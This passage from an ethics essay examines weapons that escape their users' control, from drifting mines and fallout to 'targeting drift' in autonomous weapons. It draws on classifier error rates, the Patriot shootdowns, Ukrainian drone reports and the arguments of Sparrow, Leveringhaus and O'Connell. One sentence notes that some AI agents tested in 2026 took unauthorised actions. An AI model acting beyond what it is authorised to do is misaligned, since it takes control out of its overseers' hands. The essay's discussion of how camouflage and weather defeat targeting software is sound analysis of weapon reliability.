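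A defender could answer that the user owes a duty of care to each person who comes into danger, so a good average does not determine what the user owes any one of them. Suppose patients survive equally often at two hospitals, one with old equipment and a sober surgeon, the other with excellent equipment and a drunk one. A patient harmed by the drunk surgeon's mistake has a valid complaint against him despite the hospital's good record. The villagers could make a similar complaint against an attacker who chose to be unable to help them.

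But it matters that the surgeon could have stayed sober. If the only surgeon within reach had been drinking at a wedding when the emergency came, and operating drunk gave the patient her best chance, she could hardly complain that he operated. Likewise, the farmer's neighbors could hardly complain that he had no hose if none was available, but they could if he left one in the barn to save himself the walk. So the complaint seems to depend on whether the person could reasonably have kept more control. If he could have, and it would have made people safer, someone who holds the reductive view will agree that he did wrong.

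This leaves a conclusion that is narrower than the original one but still useful. A user should keep the ability to respond unless there is a good reason to give it up, and the user must supply that reason. Critics do not first have to prove how many people will die without it, which matters when nobody knows the odds, as with a new disease. If the user has to give up the ability to recall a weapon, other measures can partly replace it. A timer ends the danger without anyone acting, and an accurate map lets somebody else clear the mines. Where neither is possible, as at Rongelap, the user can still warn or evacuate people.

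### People outside the war

In March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a sea mine drifted to the northern entrance of the Bosphorus. Turkey, which was not fighting in the war, briefly closed the strait to shipping while its divers dealt with the mine. Russia and Ukraine blamed each other for the mines drifting in the Black Sea.

Harm to people outside the countries at war may be harder to justify than the same harm to people within them. Putting someone at serious risk needs a stronger justification if that person has no part in the conflict, gains nothing from the risk and cannot avoid it. Drifting mines, fallout and disease can put people far from the fighting in that position. Using a weapon with such effects can therefore be wrong even if the same expected harm to civilians in the countries at war would be acceptable.

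Sari notes that the rule of proportionality, as the law stands, leaves no place for arguments about citizenship or allegiance, so twenty expected deaths count the same whichever country the victims come from. But neutral countries have separate protection, because the law of neutrality makes their territory inviolable. Nauru, a small Pacific state, argued in the 1996 nuclear weapons case that this law protects them from damage that a weapon causes across a border as well as from troops who cross it. The International Court of Justice agreed that neutrality applies whatever weapons the two sides use, but did not say how this applies to drifting fallout.

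A similar rule applies in peacetime. For years, fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, blew across the border and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. In 1941 an international tribunal held that no state may use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another. Canada had to pay even though the smelter was doing useful work and no one there meant to harm the American farmers. A country that releases gas in wartime has a more urgent purpose, but that doesn't give farmers downwind any more reason to accept the damage.

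The best objection to this argument is that civilians in the warring countries are often just as blameless and helpless as those in neutral ones. A three-year-old in the enemy's capital did not start the war, gets nothing from the attack and cannot leave by herself. If those facts make it especially wrong to endanger a neutral child, they seem to make it equally wrong to endanger her.

One argument for giving neutral civilians more protection than enemy civilians is that a government at war can do more about the danger. It can build shelters, arrange a truce or, as a last resort, surrender. A neutral government can also build shelters, but it cannot end the war by surrendering because it is not fighting. This difference is real, though it means little to a child whose ruler would never surrender for her sake. It probably justifies some extra protection for neutrals without making their lives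 more valuable.

The argument is more complicated when a weapon harms people born after its use. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined leaving broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. He thought it made no moral difference that the child did not yet exist when he left the glass. Leaving a mine is similar but much worse. Langan likewise considers attacks wrong if their environmental effects will eventually destroy large numbers of lives, even when the attacker does not aim to destroy the enemy's society.

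Parfit also raised a difficulty about identity. A war changes who meets whom and when they have children, so many people born twenty years later would not have existed if it had gone differently. Someone might argue that such a person cannot complain about the war she owes her life to. But she can complain about the mine without wishing that the whole war had gone differently, and being glad to exist does not oblige her to excuse the army that left it.

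A country's later generations may share in what its mines helped to defend, but a Swedish fisherman who pulls up a drifting mine in his net has probably gained nothing from it. Some dangers are also easier to avoid than others. A later government can clear mines if it has a map and enough money, but it may never be able to get rid of a disease once it is established.

The argument gives attackers a strong reason to keep harm inside the countries at war and to ensure it ends soon after the fighting does. But an attacker can harm outsiders without losing control. Russia's blockade of Ukrainian ports in 2022 helped raise food prices in countries far from the war, although Russia could have lifted it at any time. Someone who holds the reductive view could accept the whole argument by giving extra weight to harm to neutrals, and would still have no separate objection to gas that stays inside the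 countries at war.

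## How an autonomous weapon's targeting can change after deployment

*Targeting drift* is a change after deployment in whom or what an autonomous weapon strikes, caused by a change in its software or surroundings. A simple version occurs with landmines, since a mine meant for troops can kill a farmer after the troops have left, even though its trigger has not changed. An autonomous weapon can go wrong in the same way, and in other ways too, because it relies on software to tell troops and farmers apart.

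### From the sensor to the strike

Suppose an armed drone is searching for enemy trucks. Its camera takes a picture, and a *classifier*, software that sorts objects into categories, scores how closely each object resembles a military truck. Engineers train the classifier beforehand. Such systems typically learn broad categories like "military truck" or "person" from thousands of images, according to International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

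The software flags an object as a possible target only if the object's score passes a threshold. If engineers set the threshold at 0.8, the drone ignores a truck that scores 0.79. A lower threshold would flag more enemy trucks but also more civilian ones. An engagement rule then determines whether the drone attacks what the software has flagged. The rule might allow attacks only inside a certain area and before a certain time.

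A score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance that the object is a military truck. Engineers can adjust the scores to match the true odds, but the match lasts only while the drone encounters the same kinds of objects in roughly the same proportions. The software also has only the information about the situation that its sensors and makers supply. The Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that the software compares camera images with stored examples and steers towards a match, without understanding the scene as an operator would.

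Some weapons use no trained classifier. Air defences have long applied fixed rules about an object's speed, height and direction, and those rules can also work much better in one place than another.

### When the fighters leave

A hypothetical weapon has frozen software, which does not change after deployment. It flags 95% of the fighters it examines and wrongly flags 2% of the civilians. The table shows the results when it examines 10,000 people.

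| Fighters among the people examined | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of those flagged who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 100 | 97.9% |
| 5% | 475 | 190 | 71.4% |
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 32.4% |

If *p* is the proportion of fighters, the share of flagged people who are fighters is 0.95*p* ÷ (0.95*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*)). The weapon flags equal numbers of fighters and civilians when 0.95*p* = 0.02(1 − *p*), or when *p* is about 2.1%. Below that, it flags more civilians than fighters and so fails Haque's test, even though the weapon itself has not changed.

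The software is 47.5 times as likely to flag a fighter as a civilian (0.95 ÷ 0.02), but civilians can easily outnumber fighters by more than 47.5 to one, and then it will on average flag more civilians than fighters. Suppose an army releases the weapon over the streets around a barracks, where half the people outdoors are soldiers. The garrison withdraws overnight, leaving a few stragglers, and the residents come out of their cellars in the morning. If the weapon is still searching, conditions may have changed from the first row of the table to the last in a few hours, though a retest would still find error rates of 5% and 2%.

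Each civilian still faces a 2% risk of being flagged, but whether the residents are worse off than before depends on how the weapon attacks. A gun that hit everyone it flagged would hit 100 civilians in the first row and 198 in the last, mostly because the last row has more civilians to examine. A one-way drone, which destroys itself when it strikes, keeps searching until it flags someone. If an army sent 100 of these drones and each struck the first person it flagged, they would hit about two civilians when half the people were fighters, and about 68 when one in a hundred was.

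A weapon that watches a street for hours examines the same people many times. If each look carried an independent 2% risk of flagging a civilian as a target, that civilian would have about a 51% chance of being flagged at least once in 35 looks. Real errors aren't independent. The software will keep mistaking the same man's shovel for a rifle, but may never flag his neighbour. Even so, an error rate measured on single photographs can greatly understate the risk to people who live where the weapon is searching.

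### New appearances and deliberate disguise

A weapon's error rates can change when targets stop looking like the examples in its training data, which is sometimes deliberate. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, notes that a fighter can avoid recognition by not wearing a uniform, hiding his weapons or travelling with a child. She also expects adversaries to try to deceive the weapons' sensors.

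A small change in conditions can alter an autonomous weapon's targeting. In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained software on thermal images from a US Army collection. The training images showed vehicles in a desert, by day and night, at distances of 1 to 2.5 kilometres. The researchers scored the software by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many targets it finds with how many of its detections are right. It scored 99.6 at the training distances but only 37.7 at 3 kilometres, where its score was 62.2 for a T-72 tank, 39.3 for an SUV and 16.3 for a pickup truck. About three in ten of its tank labels at that distance were wrong, though the results don't show how many of those were civilian vehicles.

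The first test may have been easy, because the images came from minute-long videos and many must have been almost identical. That might explain part of the drop from the near-perfect first score. But an army that had relied on that score would still have been badly misled about how the software would perform half a kilometre further away.

Camouflage has a smaller but still large effect. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained software on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles. On a stricter version of the same score, the software got 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Leaves and branches impaired its performance most. The photographs were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, in which the vehicles were easy to see, so the test mainly measured whether the software could tell similar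 types apart. Confusing similar types could lead a weapon to strike its own side's tank, but the result does not show that the software would mistake a bus for a tank.

Weather can also affect how well software detects objects. In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) trained software on simulated aerial pictures of a city in clear weather, then tested it on three sets of pictures that mixed rain, snow, fog, dust and falling leaves. In clear weather 75% of its detections were right, compared with 35%, 16% and 50% on the three mixed sets, where it also missed far more objects. Software trained on a single kind of bad weather did better on the mixtures, with 40% to 46% of its detections right on the hardest set.

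Ngu and colleagues also added rules for discarding detections that were probably mistaken. On the hardest set, the rules raised the share of detections that were correct from 16% to 54%. The share of objects found fell only from 14% to 13%, but nearly half the remaining detections were still wrong.

Other sensors have similar problems. Thermal cameras process their images differently, so software trained on one camera model may work less well with another, according to *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026). *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (2026) warns that changing seasons, new types of drone and deliberate imitation of sounds can all cause false alarms or missed detections in systems that listen for drones. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) reports that one method for finding small objects in infrared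 images had overlap scores that ranged from 0.608 on one dataset to 0.001 on another, on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026), a paper on search and rescue, concludes that benchmark scores do not carry over to the field and that colour cameras rarely find people who are still or partly hidden. But it also cites an autonomous drone with a thermal camera that found 38 of 42 hidden people in 17 field experiments, with only one false alert. That drone flew about 35 metres up at walking pace or slower. A weapon flying that low and slowly over enemy troops would be easy to shoot down.

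For civilians, it matters most which kind of error becomes more common. The weapon in the earlier example flags 95% of fighters and 2% of civilians in a place where 5% of people are fighters, so 71.4% of the people it flags are fighters. If disguise reduced the share of fighters it flags to 60%, then 61.2% of the people flagged would be fighters. If instead the share of civilians it flags rose from 2% to just 4%, only 55.6% would be. Much of the published testing combines missed targets and false alarms in a single score. None of these tests measured how often software mistook a civilian for a fighter, so they are good evidence that recognition can fail but much weaker evidence about whom a weapon would strike when it did.

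### Learning and updates

Software could also change after deployment. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 articles, describes autonomous weapons as using self-learning to adapt over time without constant reprogramming. This is attractive because a weapon that learns from experience might keep up with an enemy who changes camouflage every week.

Targeting software that keeps learning after deployment needs correct labels for its new images. People usually label the images during training, but there may be nobody to do this over a battlefield, and the software might have to treat its own classifications as correct. Suppose it added everyone it flagged to its stock of examples of fighters. Where only 1% of people were fighters, about two-thirds of the new examples would be civilians. Training on them would make the software more likely to flag similar people, which would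 add still more civilians to the stock.

People can also cause drift by sending new software to a weapon already in use. An update may correct one weakness and create another. Stein and colleagues used artificial pictures to retrain their software to recognise camouflage. One version specialised in multi-spectral camouflage, designed to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. It scored 79.8 on that camouflage, compared with 70.9 for a more general version, but it scored 64.9 on camouflaged vehicles overall, compared with 69.9 for the general version.

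In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off. They tested publicly available models on non-public military footage, so it could not have been in the models' training data. When they retrained one model on civilian drone pictures, its score rose from 17.5 to 27.1 on footage from the air but fell from 26.9 to 18.9 on footage from the ground. An army that tested the retrained model only on footage from the air would miss this decline.

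Neither team was updating a weapon in the field, and an army could test an update thoroughly before sending it. People can also use updates to exercise control, so updates are less worrying than software that alters itself. But the soldier who released the weapon may not know that an update has changed its targeting, and a ban on learning in the field would not prevent this unless it also covered updates.

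### Several systems at once

Armies may try to reduce errors by requiring two drones to flag the same person before either attacks. If their errors were independent, both would flag only 0.04% of civilians (0.02 × 0.02) but still about 90% of fighters. Even if only 1% of people were fighters, 95.8% of those both drones flagged would be fighters.

Two drones that run the same software and view the same person from a similar angle will often make the same mistake. In the extreme case, the second drone's report adds no information and the share stays at 32.4%. A commander who sees two matching reports might then be overconfident. This problem can arise after deployment, for example if two drones run different software and one is lost and replaced with a copy of the other.

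Weapons that run different software can still make the same mistakes. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), three general-purpose AI models directed defending drones in a simulation, and each confused civilian and hostile drones at least once. In one case all three sent defenders after the same civilian drone, although one had correctly identified it as civilian and chose to capture it rather than destroy it. The examples are few and the models were not designed for weapons, so the results are weak evidence of how often this would happen in combat.

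Losing a connection can change a weapon's targeting as well. Devitt describes a drone that normally combines its own visual identification with an operator's confirmation and other intelligence. If the enemy cuts its communications, the remaining evidence may not be enough to justify an attack, and she suggests that the drone might have to withdraw. A drone that kept attacking would have the same classifier and threshold but would strike people the operator would have spared.

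Cools and Maathuis warn that a weapon's reliability can't be fully guaranteed because its subsystems can interact unpredictably. Their warning is general, and much of the case for targeting drift after deployment still rests on reasoning rather than recorded incidents. Some AI agents tested in 2026 did things they weren't authorised to do, but they were not weapons.

### Faults that show late

A weapon's first mistake may come days after deployment even if its targeting hasn't drifted. Suppose a weapon wrongly flags 2% of the civilians it examines, and it examines 20 different civilians a day. It has about a two in three chance of getting through the first day without flagging any of them, and about a 30% chance of getting through the first three days. When it does flag one, people may think its targeting has changed, even though its error rate has been the same since the first day.

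Some faults build up over time. The Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for about 100 hours. By then, a rounding error in its software had put its timing out by about a third of a second, in which an Iraqi Scud missile travels more than half a kilometre. The system looked for an incoming Scud in the wrong place and did not fire. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The software contained the error from the start, and restarting the system would have reset the timing.

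Better testing can catch a fault in the weapon, but it may not help when the mix of people around the weapon changes, because the weapon may be working exactly as its makers described. Gaps in training fall between these two cases, since they exist from the start but do no harm until conditions change. If the software was trained only on summer pictures, for example, nobody may notice the weakness until it snows. Whether the makers are to blame depends largely on whether they should have expected the weapon to be used in snow.

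Liezenga and colleagues' main result is closer to evidence of an initial fault than of drift. The best public model scored only 29.3 on the military footage, and none scored above 10 for small objects seen from the air. Some of the low scores came from harmless errors, such as outlining a tank without its gun barrel. But a weapon that relied on such a model would probably recognise targets badly from its first flight.

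Conroy (2024), who previously wrote as Devitt, accepts in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* that machine-learning systems can be very unreliable, though she thinks careful design can make autonomous weapons highly reliable at narrow tasks. She also argues that some of the most shocking harm to civilians in current wars came from AI that "did exactly as asked". In such cases the people who chose the targets are to blame, and a more reliable machine would not have helped.

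### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Twelve years after Dhahran, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams.

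A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The criteria covered many kinds of missile from around the world, and the board thought they should have been much narrower, based on what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery lacked its full communications equipment, so the battery's crew had less information with which to check the classification.

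On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, possibly because the radars of neighbouring batteries were interfering with each other. An officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready, and because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired at once. If this account is right, the harm came from several systems interacting, since each radar might have worked properly alone.

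The mix of objects in the sky also mattered. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles. The Iraqi air force hardly flew at all. The two mistaken shootdowns amounted to only about one per 20,000 sorties, but friendly aircraft made up two of the eleven objects when counted together with the nine missiles.

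The machine did not act entirely alone in either case. The crew approved the shot at the Tornado, and an officer had the launchers made ready before the second shootdown. The criteria were too broad from the start and became deadly when the sky was full of friendly aircraft. The victims were allies and comrades whom the Patriot crews had good reason to spare.

### What is confirmed in current wars

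Many AI-equipped drones in Ukraine still leave the choice of target to a person. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* describes "target lock", in which the operator marks a target and the drone's guidance software keeps following it even if Russian jamming cuts the connection. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that systems now on the battlefield largely keep a human in the loop. Target lock can prevent recall, but it gives the software much less freedom than letting it search for its own target.

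Software may have chosen the exact target of a Russian drone strike that killed a 19-year-old student and two men in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The small drone exploded near a petrol station. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which relays a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian commanders and investigators concluded that operators had sent the drone towards the station and that its software had then selected the target, probably some propane tanks. The drone hit the wall of a building next to the station.

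*Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports that the drones had no antennas for remote control. That alone proves little, because a drone can also follow a preprogrammed route. But two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks contained small Nvidia computers. Ukrainian specialists examined the code and terrain photographs stored in an unencrypted module and concluded that the makers had trained the system to recognise and attack certain objects, including propane tanks.

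Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that if the findings were confirmed, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with this kind of self-guiding AI. Ruberry (2026) describes the drone more strongly in the headline, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, but even on the Ukrainian account, people chose the petrol station.

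That account does not suggest targeting drift. The software apparently targeted the kind of object its makers had trained it to find, where its operators had sent it, and the drone then missed. One expert commenting on the account called the drone a pre-programmed tool trained in virtual reality, which also suggests that it was not learning as it flew. Sending an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city endangers civilians even if the software works perfectly.

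An expert whom UNN interviewed in September 2026 worries that a drone sent to fly 200 kilometres on its own might suffer an error on the way and threaten civilians or friendly forces. None of these reports confirms that this has happened in Ukraine. It would be hard to confirm, because a one-way drone usually destroys its computer when it strikes, and a drone without an antenna sends back no record of what its sensors detected.

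## Whether the argument reaches autonomous weapons

Gas, fallout and mines harm soldiers and civilians alike. Engineers design autonomous weapons to distinguish between the two, so an objection to gas may not apply to these weapons. Targeting drift matters because it can make a weapon lose this ability after deployment, when the people who relied on it may no longer be able to intervene.

| | Gas | Fallout | Mine | Drifting autonomous weapon |
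|---|---|---|---|---|
| What escapes control | Where the cloud goes | Where the dust lands | Who sets it off, and when | Whom or what it strikes |
| What caps the total harm | The amount of gas | The size and design of the bomb | One explosion per mine | Ammunition, fuel and the number of weapons |
| Whether anyone can stop it | Not once it is in the air | No, though people can shelter or leave | Yes, by clearing it, but slowly | Yes, if the radio link works and someone notices the fault |
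| What the user knows at release | The forecast and the wind nearby | The expected yield and the forecast | The place and the kind of harm, but not the victim | The target profile and past test results, which may no longer hold |
| Whether it tells fighters from civilians | No | No | No | Yes, with errors that can grow |

Unlike contagious disease, all four weapons have a cap on the harm they can cause. An army that releases 1,000 one-way drones can cause at most 1,000 explosions, however badly the software fails. But every copy of the software may contain the same fault, so all 1,000 drones could make the same mistake on the same day, which would be very unlikely with 1,000 soldiers.

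Whether anyone can stop an autonomous weapon depends partly on what the term covers. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects twelve official definitions. China's, from 2018, includes "impossibility for termination" and an ability to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The Dutch definition of 2017 covers weapons deployed on the understanding that nobody can stop the attack once it has begun. Both therefore exclude a drone with a working off switch. The Red Cross's definition doesn't require that the weapon be unstoppable, so it also covers drones that an operator can call back.

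### Which of the earlier arguments carry over

The reductive view applies unchanged to autonomous weapons. A drifting weapon is worse than a stable one to the extent that it is likely to kill more civilians. The related demand that attackers have some idea of the harm they are risking also applies, but its force depends on how well the weapon can be tested. An army can test frozen software thousands of times in conditions like those it expects, which nobody can do with a new plague. Software that keeps learning after release is much harder to test, because it may have changed by the time it strikes.

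The setting also matters. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, a critic of autonomous weapons, accepts that they might reliably identify submarines, aircraft or artillery in a defined area with few civilians, and concludes that they are not inherently indiscriminate. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, also accepts that using one in an extremely remote place might not be reckless, though he thinks it would be reckless in many of the places where states have fought over the past 25 years.

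The duty to keep the ability to respond applies strongly to a weapon that searches for hours. An off switch only partly satisfies this duty, because the operator also has to find out that something has gone wrong. An officer who releases gas can at least see it moving the wrong way, but if a weapon has begun to mistake farmers for fighters, its reports may look like a series of successful strikes. If there were a 30% chance that someone noticed the error in time, and the recall then worked nine times in ten, it would prevent harm in only 27% of cases (0.3 × 0.9).

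Sparrow doubts that designers could solve this by having the weapon refer uncertain cases to a human, because a machine that cannot assess a situation reliably may also fail to detect when it needs help. Drift strengthens his point, since software can misclassify an unfamiliar object with high confidence.

Leveringhaus compares autonomous weapons to landmines and unexploded bombs. He asks how an operator could regain control of an autonomous submarine somewhere on the high seas after a war has ended. It might still be much more ready to fight than an old mine, although it would eventually run out of power. It could also sink neutral ships, so the argument about harm to neutrals applies to it. That argument has little force against a drone with a half-hour battery, released far from any border.

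Haque's test applies less certainly to autonomous weapons than to long-lasting mines. Such mines will almost certainly fail it eventually, because civilians usually return home. An autonomous weapon that passes the test at release may or may not fail it later, and the test doesn't specify how likely a later failure must be to make the release wrong.

The argument from intention changes the most when applied to autonomous weapons. When gas drifts into a village, the commander can say that the deaths were a side effect of attacking the barracks. The user of an autonomous weapon can't say this about a farmer misidentified as a soldier, because the farmer was the strike's only target. The user has to plead mistaken identity instead, like a soldier who shoots a farmer in the dark. That can be a good excuse, but only for someone who took enough care to avoid the mistake. It is harder to accept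 from someone who released the weapon knowing that its targeting might drift, because they foresaw such mistakes.

### Sparrow on weapons that are evil in themselves

A weapon is evil in itself, or *malum in se*, if using it is wrong whatever the results. In 2016 Sparrow asked whether autonomous weapons are evil in this sense. He had in mind weapons so complex that, even when they work perfectly, it is somewhat uncertain whom they will attack and why.

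He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war people must treat those they attack as persons. A soldier who checks whether a man is a combatant acknowledges that the man might have a right not to be attacked. If a machine selects the man instead, that relationship seems to be missing, because in a sense nobody has decided whether this particular man should die.

Sparrow then raises a serious difficulty for this argument. An officer who launches a cruise missile at a point 1,000 kilometres away probably doesn't know whom it will kill, and a soldier who lays a mine cannot know. If they can still have the right kind of relationship with their victims, perhaps an officer who releases an autonomous weapon can too, since she is using it as a tool. Leveringhaus makes a similar comparison with mortar fire, where nobody may ever know why a shell killed one enemy soldier and missed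 the two beside him. He doubts that a machine's selection among the three is any more insulting.

Sparrow's final argument is therefore about what using such a weapon expresses. Mutilating a dead enemy causes him no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it shows contempt for his humanity. What counts as contempt depends partly on shared conventions, and Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill. He concludes that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves because using them disrespects the people they kill. He admits that the case is weaker than critics might like, since it rests on convention, but thinks it is strong enough to justify a ban.

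This argument has little to do with losing control. Using a weapon that struck only enemy soldiers and never drifted would be just as disrespectful, and releasing gas that accidentally drifted into a village might show no contempt for anyone there. The argument also depends on attitudes that could change. If armies used autonomous weapons for thirty years and the public got used to them, the convention might disappear, and the wrong would apparently disappear with it. Leveringhaus warns more generally that revulsion is a poor guide to ethics, because people are repelled by some harmless things and not by some serious wrongs.

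### The power to refuse

Leveringhaus argues instead that when a machine takes over, people lose the chance to refuse to kill or to change their minds at the last moment. Many soldiers have held their fire when ordered to shoot, but an autonomous weapon will attack once it has selected a target.

George Orwell described deciding not to shoot an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War. The man had jumped out of a trench and was running along the top in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, partly because of the trousers. The man was a lawful target, so a perfectly accurate weapon programmed to attack enemy soldiers would have fired.

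Leveringhaus argues that pity and mercy can be good reasons to hold back even when killing is permissible, and that something is lost if nobody can act on them. He does not claim that the man had a right to be spared. On the usual view, combatants may kill one another.

A missile already in flight is a difficult case for this argument. It has no one aboard who could take pity on the people it will hit, and the crew that launched it may be unable to call it back. If that is acceptable, it is hard to see why an autonomous weapon is worse. Leveringhaus considers a similar objection about high-altitude bombing, in which the pilots never see the people below. He answers that a bomber pilot still has to decide whether to press the button, while an autonomous weapon removes human agency entirely once someone has deployed it.

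The same answer would work fairly well for the missile. The person who launched it could have refused to attack that target. Someone deciding whether to release an autonomous weapon can refuse to release it, but can't refuse any particular killing, because nothing has yet settled who the targets will be.

The difference is still one of degree. A cruise missile may take an hour to arrive, and by then the people at the target may not be the ones its crew expected. Leveringhaus accepts this kind of implication, and says that many established weapons may be more troubling than people assume. He also allows that autonomous weapons could be justified if they saved enough lives, though their defenders would have to show that the number of lives saved was large.

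Soldiers' power to refuse orders probably deserves only modest weight, because some use it to spare an enemy but others use it to kill civilians whom their orders protect. The argument based on this power also applies to a weapon that works perfectly, so targeting drift does not strengthen it.

Drift matters much more to Leveringhaus's point about recklessness. He asks how anyone could be certain that a learning robot would not come to treat children in general as threats after a child threw a rock at it. He has no evidence that a weapon has ever done this, and the example doesn't apply to frozen software. But it describes a mistake that a soldier would be very unlikely to make and that testers might not think to check for.

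### O'Connell's case for a ban

Mary Ellen O'Connell, a professor of international law at Notre Dame, argues in *Banning Autonomous Weapons* that existing law already forbids autonomous weapons and that an express ban would make this clearer. She thinks the relevant rules rest on moral principles that governments cannot reinterpret to suit a new technology.

O'Connell argues that armies must treat weapons that learn as potentially indiscriminate, because nobody can predict what they will learn. A programmer might specify members of Islamic State as targets, and the weapon might then learn to attack anti-government protesters in Iran. The Iranian government calls the protesters terrorists and puts them under surveillance, so data about them could resemble data about Islamic State.

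The argument is a good one against weapons that alter their own targeting after release. It is less convincing when the only problem is that nobody understands how the software works. An army can measure how often a device makes mistakes without being able to explain them, just as doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered how it relieves pain. Such measurements hold only while conditions stay similar. Not understanding the software therefore makes it harder to foresee when the error rate will change, but it doesn't make every strike unpredictable.

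O'Connell also worries that a learning weapon could start a war by attacking where the law allows no force. This resembles the danger of nuclear escalation, except that escalation normally begins with an attack that somebody ordered, whereas a learning weapon might attack without an order.

Her other main argument would still apply if engineers made the weapons fully predictable. She holds that respect for human dignity requires a person with a conscience to be present at any decision to take a life, and she compares killing by autonomous weapons to the slaughter of cattle by robots. She thinks even a morally bad decision by a human respects the victim more than a machine's imitation of compassion does. That would be hard to explain to parents whose child died because a frightened soldier fired too soon, if a more cautious machine would have waited.

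### The claim that autonomous weapons could spare civilians

The best argument for autonomous weapons is that they might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. The US government has told other states that the technology could reduce civilian casualties, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin has defended the idea for years. Wood sets out a strong version of the argument in *The Problem with Killer Robots*.

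Much of the harm that soldiers do to civilians comes from anger, fear and exhaustion, which machines don't have. Wood cites a survey of American troops in Iraq that the US Surgeon General published in 2006. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About 4% of soldiers and 7% of marines admitted to harming non-combatants unnecessarily, and troops with high levels of anger were twice as likely to behave unethically.

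A robot also has no life to protect. If it can't tell whether a boy is holding a rifle or a toy, it can wait or move closer, while a soldier who did so might die. The robot may lose its chance to attack, or the enemy may destroy it, but neither is as bad as killing the boy.

Soldiers' conduct can also get worse after deployment. In the same survey, unethical behaviour was 1.5 to 2 times as likely among troops whose unit had suffered a casualty. A fair comparison therefore has to weigh targeting drift against the changes war produces in people. One difference is that comrades and officers may notice when a soldier becomes violent, though only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the marines said they would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant.

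Suppose soldiers sent to clear a town would kill three civilians on average, while an autonomous weapon would kill one if its targeting stayed stable and 11 if it drifted. If *p* is the chance of drift, the weapon's expected toll is 1 × (1 − *p*) + 11*p*, or 1 + 10*p*, which is below three as long as *p* is below 20%. On the reductive view, the army should prefer the weapon even if it has a 15% chance of drifting. But an army probably has much better evidence about its soldiers than about *p*.

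Sparrow rejects this way of comparing them. A unit that negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters can't excuse itself by pointing out that other units kill three, because its soldiers could have avoided negligence altogether. He argues that the proper standard for protecting non-combatants from deliberate or negligent attack may be perfection, even though soldiers seldom meet it. That seems right about negligence, but some civilians will die in most wars even if everyone takes care. A standard that neither option can meet is little help to a commander who has taken all reasonable care with both and expects the weapon to kill fewer people.

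Some defenders appeal to what civilians want. Sparrow discusses a claim by Brian Williams that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Sparrow replies that a choice between two threats of death is not meaningful consent. The preference is still some evidence about which threat was smaller, but it is only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons, because humans chose those drones' targets.

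Counting civilian deaths also leaves out soldiers who have stopped fighting, whom the law protects too. Sparrow points out that a soldier lying badly wounded may look like one lying in ambush, and that a ship with disabled guns may look the same on radar as one that can still fight. A weapon could correctly identify a man as an enemy soldier, but shooting him would still be wrong if he had surrendered a minute earlier.

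Wood argues that if the claims about precision are true, autonomous weapons should not be lethal. He reasons that a machine that aims better than any soldier and has no need to protect itself could often disable an enemy without killing him, and the law forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Non-lethal weapons would also reduce the harm from drift, because a farmer whom the software mistook for a fighter might survive. The proposal seems hard to apply to an explosive one-way drone.

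In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) defend autonomous weapons without relying on how many lives they save overall. They judge the weapons mainly by whether they distribute the risks of war fairly. An army that protected its own soldiers by shifting danger onto villagers might fail that test even if fewer people died overall.

### The comparison with self-driving cars

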